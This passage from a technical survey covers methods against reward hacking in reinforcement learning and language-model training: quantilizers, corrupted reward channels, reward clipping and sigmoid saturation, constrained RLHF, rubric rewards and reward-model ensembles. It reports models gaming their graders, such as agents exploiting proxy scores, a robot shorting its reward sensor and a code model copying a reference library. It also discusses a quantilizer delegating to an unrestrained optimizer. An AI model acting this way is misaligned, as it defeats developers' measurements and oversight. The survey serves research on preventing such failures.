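Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can mask hidden harm in the base. A company might rate its maintenance workers on speed, for example. Careful inspections are slow and prevent accidents, while rushed jobs are fast and cause them. The benefits and harms might cancel out across all jobs, but a quantilizer that ranks jobs by speed keeps only the rushed ones, and the average over all jobs doesn't show how harmful those are. Carey shows that only imitation has any guarantee if the hidden part has no limit in either direction.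 If it has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization, depending on the numbers.

### Three games with misleading scores

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the proxy differed from the true objective. Recordings of people playing the games served as the base distribution. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the top-scoring fraction of the recordings. Carey compared them with networks trained to imitate all the recordings and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy.

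| Game | Proxy | True objective | What the reinforcement learning agent did | Quantilizer compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (901 recordings) | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper (3,835 recordings) | Average forward lean | Keep going and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at $q=0.01$, little different at higher $q$ |
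| Video Pinball (380 recordings) | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true objective in all three games. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but plain imitation did better than quantilization in two of them.

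The pattern also doesn't match the theory. The guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part is a penalty, so it can never be positive. Carey points out that the networks were trained on only a sample of the base distribution and could only approximate its top fraction. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games, which is very little training data. Lowering $q$ didn't clearly raise the proxy score in that game, so the networks probably hadn't learned to play like the best recordings.

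### Faulty reward readings

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents that receive false rewards in some situations. In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and the sensor then reads the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there.

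Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, at least a share $1-\delta$ of states give a reward of $\delta$ or more, and a share $\varepsilon$ of all states are corrupt. In the worst case, every corrupt state looks good and is worth nothing. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most $\varepsilon/(1-\delta)$, and its average true reward is at least

$$\delta\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\Big)$$

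The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt\varepsilon$, which guarantees a reward of at least $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)^2$ out of a possible 1. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this guarantee is about 0.94, while an agent that seeks the highest reading can lose almost all of the reward. Random choice helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones an optimizer would choose. If sensor faults were scattered at random, choosing at random would not help.

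Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. Each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, while one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with a version of Q-learning that chose actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Randomized Q-learning | Quantilizer, $\delta=0.2$ | Quantilizer, $\delta=0.5$ | Quantilizer, $\delta=0.8$ |
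|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes settled on the corrupt tile. Choosing evenly among four goal tiles and one corrupt tile would give an average reward of 0.72, close to the measured rewards. With only one goal tile, choosing evenly would give 0.45, and the quantilizer earned less than that at every threshold.

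The result depends heavily on what the agent samples. If thousands of routes lead to a single corrupt state, an agent that picks at random from high-scoring *policies* will nearly always end up there. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the policies in the pool to earn their rewards from separate sets of states. They say the resulting algorithm needs too much data, memory and computation for practical use.

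They also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose from a wide range of winning routes.

### Aiming at a target instead of a high score

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that aim for a range of acceptable totals instead of trying to raise a score. The user chooses which quantities to total and sets the range, which the paper calls an aspiration. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

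The agent uses a model of its environment to work out which average totals it can still reach from each situation. It picks an action and sets a new target for every situation that could follow, so that each new target is reachable and their average stays within the original target range. It repeats this until the task ends. Usually many policies meet the original target, so the designers can favor conservative ones.

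If the model is right, the expected totals are guaranteed to fall in the range. But a policy with an expected total of ten could still buy nothing half the time and twenty pieces the other half, unless the designers add a rule against it. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that none of the quantities measure. A quantilizer does limit unmeasured harm, but only relative to its base distribution, and an aspiration-based agent doesn't need a base distribution.

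### Finding a base worth trusting

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how designers would estimate its average error $c$ or choose an acceptable risk $r$. Given $c$ and $r$, the right fraction is $q=c/r$. If the proxy overestimates ordinary actions by 0.1 points on average and the designers can accept an overestimate of 2 points, $q$ is 5%. If the average error is actually 1 point, the same $q$ allows an overestimate of up to 20 points.

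They also warn that lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. The hard programming problem from earlier shows how. Genuine solutions make up 1.98% of the model's programs, and programs that special-case the tests make up 1%. Suppose the grader scores the cheats slightly higher, perhaps because they run faster:

| Fraction $q$ | Genuine solutions | Cheats | Failures |
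|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 0.03 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The guarantee holds in every row, since cheating never rises more than $1/q$-fold, but it gives little protection when the base already cheats 1% of the time. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to preventing rare disasters than to removing common faults. If the grader scored cheats slightly *lower* than genuine solutions, the 0.01-quantilizer would never cheat.

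A base distribution learned from human behavior adds the source of error that Cohen and colleagues found in KL penalties. If the learned model assigns a 1% probability to a harmful action that people never take, a 0.01-quantilizer could take that action every time and stay within its limit.

Repeated training weakens the limit too. When developers filter a model's outputs by score and train the model to imitate the best ones, they are quantilizing it. If they repeat this with each new model as the base, then after $i$ rounds an output can be up to $(1/q)^i$ times as likely as it was under the original model.

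A quantilizer could also build or call on a second system that optimizes without restraint. MIRI argues that it would rarely do so if such delegation is very unusual in the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant reply, in effect, that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own restraint in the agents it builds. How much this matters depends on the base distribution, because office workers seldom build powerful optimizers, while training them is ordinary work for an agent that does machine learning research.

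### The cost in performance

Researchers at Google DeepMind consider quantilizers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), along with satisficers, which take the first action that scores above some threshold. The researchers expect such methods to have a "significant performance cost" because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and doubt that the added safety would be worth it. They acknowledge that most methods for limiting optimization have not been tested in frontier systems, so this is a prediction.

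Quantilizers are poorly suited to tasks where success is rare. In an earlier example, training with a KL penalty of 0.1 raised a one-in-a-million solution to about 2% of outputs. A 0.01-quantilizer would raise it to at most 1 in 10,000. Matching the 2% would take a $q$ of about 1 in 20,000, which means generating around 20,000 outputs for each answer. The limit on hidden harm would then be too loose to offer much protection.

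A quantilizer can perform almost as well as best-of-n. Direct tests of quantilizers on language models are scarce, but *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) effectively includes one. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each math problem, ranked them with a reward model, and recorded the share of correct answers among the top 1, 5, 10 and 25. A quantilizer that picked at random from one of these groups would have exactly that group's accuracy. The researchers tested two reward models on school-level problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

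| Answers kept | $q$ | Weaker grader, GSM8K | Weaker grader, MATH | Stronger grader, GSM8K | Stronger grader, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 (best-of-50) | 0.02 | 80.8% | 43.8% | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| Top 5 | 0.1 | 81.9% | 45.8% | 84.5% | 51.1% |
| Top 10 | 0.2 | 82.1% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 50.3% |
| Top 25 | 0.5 | 81.1% | 46.1% | 81.8% | 47.0% |

With the weaker grader, picking from the top 10 answers beat taking the top answer by 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH. With the stronger grader, taking the top answer was best, and picking from the top 10 scored about a point lower. Developers could use the same answers better by taking a majority vote. With the weaker grader, a vote among the top 10 was right on 56.0% of the MATH problems.

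More recent experiments have mostly tested relatives of the quantilizer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the output's measured score. A lower $\lambda$ makes the choice more random. Like ordinary best-of-n, it can't make any output more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the original model. The paper's algorithm for choosing $\lambda$ avoided much of the damage from over-optimization, but it needs true scores for a sample of outputs, so a designer without a trusted measurement can't use it.

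Other researchers change the score instead of randomizing the choice. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares several such adjustments on two human-preference datasets, and a simple one based on answer length did better than the earlier methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticizes a previous conservative method for rejecting better answers that are only slightly unusual. DeepMind's researchers make much the same complaint about quantilizers. On GSM8K, the paper's own method kept improving as the number of samples grew, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

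Results with robots have been less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft best-of-n on models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. The researchers tried four levels of randomness with 75 candidate actions and found only a modest benefit. No single level of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of grading error they tested.

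## Clipping and saturating the reward

A quantilizer uses scores only to rank outputs, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. An exploit that scores three times as high as a legitimate solution can therefore change the policy much more. Designers can reduce this effect by keeping the same grader but transforming its scores before training uses them, so that very high scores add little or no extra reward.

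### What survives under each rule

A fixed ceiling $c$ replaces the score $r$ with $\min(r,c)$, so every score above $c$ gets the same reward. Clipping to a band replaces any score outside $\mu\pm s$ with the nearest edge of the band, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of recent scores. Rescaling changes the units but keeps different scores distinct. Standardizing replaces $r$ with $(r-\mu)/s$, and min-max scaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1.

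Smooth saturation usually uses the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A centered sigmoid gives a reward of $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the reward model's score for the new answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is its score for an answer from the reference model. Reward models are trained on comparisons using the same function, so this reward equals the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

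Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 1, 4 and 12. The answer that scored 12 might be excellent, or it might exploit a flaw in the reward model. In the table, the ceiling is 5, the running mean is 4 with a standard deviation of 3, scores so far range from 0 to 12, and the reference answer scored 2.

| Rule | Pays for 1 | Pays for 4 | Pays for 12 | Share of the total gap between the 4 and the 12 |
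|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 4 | 12 | 73% |
| Ceiling | 1 | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| Running band | 1 | 4 | 7 | 50% |
| Standardizing | −1 | 0 | 2.67 | 73% |
| Min-max scaling | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1 | 73% |
| Centered sigmoid | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Log of the centered sigmoid | −1.31 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 10% |

The last column matters most, because designers can undo a change of units by adjusting the KL penalty.

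PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, clips a probability ratio rather than the reward. The ratio is each token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Once it leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further doesn't increase the training objective in that update. This limits the size of each step, but not the reward a score can produce. Changes can still compound across updates, so a rare token that becomes 20% more likely in each of 25 updates ends up about 95 times as likely.

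Capping rewards is older than language models. When DeepMind trained one algorithm on many Atari games in the 2010s, it counted every gain in points as 1 and every loss as −1 because the games' scores differed so much in scale. This let the same training settings work across games, but it also removed the difference between large and small rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both counted as 1.

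### Nine ways to train one small model

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared most of these rules on Gemma2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate good answers, then used this version as both the starting point for PPO and the reference model. Their reward model picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time. They ran PPO with each method for one pass through about 33,000 examples.

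The table compares the resulting models with the starting model. The win rate is measured on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public set of prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judges the answers, and the win rate is corrected for answer length. MT-Bench is a conversation benchmark scored out of 10.

| Method | Win rate | Answer length (start = 1) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |
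| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1.2 | 4.73 |
| Starting model | 50.0% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Log of the centered sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Standardizing | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Running band | 0.0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Regularized reward model | 0.0% | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| Reward model with length separated out | 0.0% | 4.1 | 1.36 |

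Training on the raw score kept raising the model's proxy score, but its answers filled up with impressive phrases that made no sense together. In a later run on other data, a model trained on raw scores was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It responded by praising Caribbean beaches at length.

Clipping to the running band did no better, although a fixed ceiling helped in a separate test, where lower ceilings gave higher win rates. Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the formula suggests a reason. Standardizing has no upper limit, and the band moves up with the scores. If the running mean in the earlier example rises to 10 and the standard deviation falls to 2, the band covers 8 to 12. The answers that scored 1 and 4 then both get a reward of 8, while the one that scored 12 still gets 12. A poor answer and a decent one now earn the same reward,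 and scores still count in full in the part of the range where the grader is least reliable.

Min-max scaling doesn't flatten anything either, but it may succeed because it weakens optimization. It divides by the full range of scores, which is always at least twice the standard deviation and usually much more. With the KL penalty fixed, the score therefore counts for less than it does under standardizing. Weaker optimization would delay over-optimization without preventing it, and the longer runs fit this explanation. When Fu and colleagues continued for a second pass through the data, the win rates for min-max scaling and the averaged reward models fell, while the centered sigmoid's stayed fairly steady.

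The researchers also compared the reward model's estimated chance of beating the reference answer with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The estimate tracked the verdicts up to about 0.8 but was a poor guide above that. An answer reaches 0.8 when it scores 1.4 points above the reference, and the sigmoid limits the reward for any further increase in score to another 0.2.

Applying the sigmoid to uncentered scores worked much worse. Centering helps because the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so its centered scores begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and the policy learns fastest. Centering with one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as using ten.

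### How much the comparison shows

The gap between 0.1% and 71% reflects how badly the baseline failed more than how good the sigmoid is. Both runs used a light KL penalty of 0.005 per nat, which restrained the sigmoid run more because a sigmoid reward can never exceed 1. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate under the raw score. They also acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint from a run. Its main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training if they can measure quality only occasionally.

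The researchers then compared the sigmoid with the raw score on four base models, using conversations in which people had rated helpfulness and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, training on the raw score eventually damaged both Gemma models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the sigmoid prevented this each time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily with either reward. Two of the researchers also judged 200 of the comparisons for the smaller Gemma model trained with the sigmoid. One preferred the trained model's answer in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

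The results support the direction of the effect on chat models of up to 9 billion parameters. They don't show how the rules would rank on a larger model, with a better reward model, or on reasoning tasks, which the researchers left for later work. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, also beat the sigmoid in several of these comparisons.

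### When the algorithm rescales the scores anyway

The sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. For the Llama model, the win rate with the raw score fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while the sigmoid run ended near 62%. For the Qwen model, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%).

Fu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward and that GRPO does not use. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to erratic updates. Results from A2C, another algorithm with a critic, partly fit this explanation. Under A2C, the smaller Gemma model had a win rate of 40% with the raw score and about 74% with the sigmoid. The larger Gemma model had a win rate of zero with the raw score, but the Llama model was stable with both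 the raw score and the sigmoid.

On this account, part of the sigmoid's benefit under PPO comes from numerical stability rather than protection from a flawed grader. But the theorem offered in support is weak, because it only limits the variance of the total reward to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.999$, which makes that limit a million.

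GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any linear rescaling and can also undo saturation. If half the answers to a prompt score 8 and half score 12, with a reference score of 2, the sigmoid gives rewards of 0.998 and 0.99995. Because the standard deviation of these rewards is tiny, GRPO normalizes them to −1 and 1, the same values it would produce from the raw scores. A hard ceiling of 5 would give all the answers the same reward, so the difference in their scores would not affect training.

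The sigmoid still changes the result when the scores in a group vary widely. GRPO turns raw scores of 1, 4 and 12 into −1.0, −0.4 and 1.4, so training makes the middle answer less likely. If the scores pass through the sigmoid first, the values are −1.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and training makes the middle answer more likely.

### Why diminishing returns favor weak answers

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid rule from a statement of what training should achieve. Suppose the designers want the reference model's answers, restricted to the good ones, where "good" means that a person would prefer the answer to a chosen reference answer. By Bayes' rule, the policy they want is proportional to

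$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)$$

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$, where $u$ is whatever reward training uses. With $\beta=1$, the two agree if

$$u(y)=\log P(\text{good}\mid y)=\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A different $\beta$ raises the probability of being good to the power $1/\beta$.

If two answers beat the reference answer with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, few people would notice the difference, and a reward model can hardly measure it. Training on raw scores still multiplies the better answer's odds relative to the other by 10 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about ten billion when $\beta$ is 0.1. With the log-sigmoid, the factors are 1.01 and 1.1. For two weak answers, with probabilities 0.01 and 0.1, the raw score multiplies the odds by 11 and the log-sigmoid by 10 when $\beta$ is 1, so the log-sigmoid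 keeps almost all the incentive to improve weak answers.

A policy learns many prompts at once. Under the log-sigmoid, once the answers to easy prompts are good enough, improving them further earns almost nothing, so most of the reward left to gain is on prompts where the model still does badly. The plain sigmoid also flattens for very bad answers, so it gives little reward for improving them. Four points below the reference, reward rises at a rate of about 0.98 per point of raw score under the log-sigmoid but only 0.02 under the sigmoid. However, the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a terrible answer can still produce a huge negative reward.

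Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model to be helpful or harmless, using many strengths of the KL penalty. According to two separate judges, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw score at every distance from the starting model. The advantage therefore can't come simply from a heavier effective penalty, a possibility that Fu and colleagues' comparison leaves open. They got a much worse result from the log-sigmoid, but they tried it at only one penalty strength. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, very high and very low scores both became rarer. The model also wrote fewer answers as lists and told people to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward models overrated.

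The choice of reference matters too. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness they used the score of a stock refusal. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because subtracting a constant from the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy the same. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference did worse than using the raw score. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 5 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. A single fixed ceiling has the same weakness, since it can stop all progress on some prompts and never take effect on others.

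### A separate stopping point for each score

Many developers add up several scores, and each may stop tracking quality at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, look for that level, which they call the proxy point, and train the model to reach it and go no further. Their most successful version solves

$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi[r_i]=\theta_i\ \text{ for every score } i$$

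where $\theta_i$ is the proxy point of score $i$. This turns the usual objective around, because the model now stays as close to its starting point as the targets allow. Each score has a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The weight rises while the average score is below its target and falls once the score passes it. It can even turn negative, so that training pushes the score back down.

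The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured overlap with the wording of the real next line, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of text quality served as the gold reward. The gold reward rose and then fell as either score increased. Because the two scores are correlated, the proxy points shifted when the researchers considered both together, and these joint targets worked better than targets found one score at a time.

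The constrained method ended with a higher gold reward than ordinary PPO with tuned fixed weights, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low sped up early progress but left the model at a lower level, while setting them 10% too high led to over-optimization. A simpler version, which maximized the weighted sum and only forbade each score from exceeding its target, was less stable and performed worse.

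This precision depends on a trusted measurement. The researchers needed ten training runs to locate the proxy points, though a search that adjusted the targets during a single run did nearly as well with much less computation. Developers with such a measurement could also use it to stop training early, but that ends progress on every score at once. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, but the adapted method still needs a gold model to find the proxy point. *L3Ms* (2024) reports that learning the weights is extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

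These targets limit the average score, which is looser than capping the score of each answer. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the average, unlike capping every score, does not prevent the failure caused by heavy-tailed error.

### Bounded scores that models still exploit

Capping the reward helps only if exploits would otherwise score higher than legitimate solutions. On pass-or-fail tests, a program that passes by cheating gets the same reward as a correct one, so a cap doesn't help.

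In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe how this happens in training. They rewarded a model for writing fast programs for graphics processors. A correct program earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to an existing version, and an incorrect one earned nothing. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often called or copied the existing version. The result runs at about the original speed, so it would earn around 1.3, no more than an ordinary correct program that the model wrote itself. But the model could rarely write a correct program itself, so the copies were often the only answers that earned anything.

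GRPO then magnified the difference. If one answer in a group of 16 earns a reward and the others earn zero, its normalized score is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether the reward is 0.3 or 300, so capping the reward at any positive value would not have changed the update. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model and gave zero to any program that used the existing library's functions. The stricter check was still necessary with the stronger model because it had rewritten the easy operations and used the library for the slow ones.

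Rubric scores also have a maximum. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, and an AI judge scores an answer by how many it meets, often with some weighted more than others. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on health questions with a small judge. The reward rose even as the answers met less of the rubric, according to a panel of stronger judges. The small judge kept giving credit for required content that the answers left out entirely.

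A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. In a medical experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds that quality outside the training domain rises and then falls under rubric rewards, much as gold reward did in Gao's experiments.

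### When every answer gets full marks

However, a ceiling hides real differences among the best answers. If the answer that scored 12 in the earlier example is superb, a ceiling of 5 gives it only one point more than the answer that scored 4, and the same reward as a good answer that scored 5. Training then doesn't reward the model for improving beyond good answers.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,653 groups of eight answers that a model produced during training, all scored with rubrics. In 24.5% of the groups, all eight answers got the same score, which gave GRPO no training signal. Every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of those ties, so the ties usually arose because the rubrics were too easy to separate the answers, and very rarely because they rejected every answer. Across all groups, the typical spread between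 answers' scores fell from 0.073 to 0.064 during training.

Chen and colleagues already rewrote their rubrics whenever ties became common. In another run, they alternated between training the model and the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. The share of tied groups was 27% to 32% up to step 800 and reached 44% at step 1,000. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the model's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. *RARE* (2026) tracks individual criteria for video scripts and finds that more of the criteria give all eight scripts full credit as training continues.

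When every answer gets the top score, the answers may all be good, or they may all satisfy the judge in the same way without being good. A developer can't tell which from the scores alone. *EvoRubric* (2026) removes criteria that every answer meets. This makes room for more demanding ones, but the model's reward no longer drops if it later stops meeting the old criterion.

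## Combining several reward models

If one reward model gives eight answers the top score, a second may still distinguish between them or give them all lower scores. Developers can therefore score each output with several reward models, called an ensemble, and train on a combination of the scores. An exploit then earns a high reward only if most of the models overrate it, or if one overrates it by a very wide margin.

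### How each rule treats the same scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores. More cautious rules take the median or the minimum, or subtract a penalty when the graders disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract a multiple of the variance of the $k$ scores:

$$R=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

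*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the standard deviation instead. The table applies these rules to invented scores from five graders. The last column uses $\lambda=0.5$, which worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments.

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
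| Ordinary answer | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Excellent answer that one grader underrates | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Exploit that one grader overrates | 2, 2, 2, 2, 27 | 7 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −43 |
| Exploit that every grader overrates | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Among the first three outputs, the mean ranks the exploit highest because one score of 27 outweighs four scores of 2. The minimum ranks the ordinary answer highest, while the median and both penalties put the excellent one first. All the rules rank the last output above the other three because no grader gives it a low score.

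The mean gives each grader's score a weight of one fifth but doesn't limit how much a single high score can raise the result. Capping each score at 10 before averaging would lower the first exploit's mean to 3.6, below the ordinary answer's.

The minimum and the median also need reward models that use the same scale. Two equally good reward models can give scores that differ by a constant, because training on comparisons doesn't fix the overall level. If one model's scores are always far lower, the minimum is just that model's score and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each reward model to make the two scores in every comparison add up to about zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because a constant shifts the mean score of every answer to a prompt equally.

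### The limit set by shared mistakes

Averaging helps to the extent that the graders' errors cancel. Suppose each of $k$ graders has an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two graders have correlation $c$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $k$ variances of $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $cs^2$, and taking the mean divides the total by $k^2$:

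$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{k\,s^2+k(k-1)\,c\,s^2}{k^2}=s^2\Big(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\Big)$$

Adding graders shrinks only the second term. The table shows how much of a single grader's error variance is left.

| Correlation $c$ | 2 graders | 5 graders | 10 graders | No limit on graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 82% | 80% |

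If the correlation between graders is 0.5, averaging five of them leaves 60% of a single grader's variance, and no number of graders can bring it below 50%. In general, averaging $k$ graders with correlation $c$ reduces the variance as much as averaging $k/(1+(k-1)c)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five graders are equivalent to about 1.7 independent graders, and this number approaches two as more graders are added.

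Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that a panel of four real reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like a mistake all four reward models share. They also cite Guneet Kohli's 2026 paper on panels of AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. By the formula, nine judges are worth two independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.44.

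The variance also limits how much the mean score can overstate the quality of the output that best-of-n chooses. If the graders' errors average zero on each prompt and have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, Afrin and Shihab show that the chosen output's mean score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average. When the averaged error follows a bell curve, $v$ is its variance. Cutting $v$ to 60% has the same effect on this limit as replacing $n$ with $n^{0.6}$, so choosing from 1,000 outputs with five such graders has the same limit as choosing from 63 with one. The limit still grows with $n$, so a large enough search can offset the ensemble's benefit.

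Penalizing disagreement doesn't remove shared mistakes either. Suppose every grader adds three points for an answer in list form. The scores would be the same if lists were in fact worth three points more. No calculation on the graders' scores can distinguish the two cases, so the designers need some outside measurement of quality.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives one reason averaging helps. It proves that the gain from training on a proxy carries over to the gold reward if the two rewards are close on the original model's outputs, and derives how quickly averaging brings an ensemble closer to the gold reward. By the formula above, shared errors limit how close the ensemble can get.

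### Synthetic labels and human labels

Coste and colleagues reported the most encouraging early results. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues and trained five small proxies on labels from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The proxies differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

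With proxy reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold reward of best-of-n sampling by up to about 30% over a single proxy, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. As the number of samples grew, the gold reward eventually fell only when the ensemble averaged the proxies' scores and the labels were noisy, and never when it took the minimum score or penalized variance among the scores.

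In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Four graders usually did about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretraining run with ensembles built from five separate runs.

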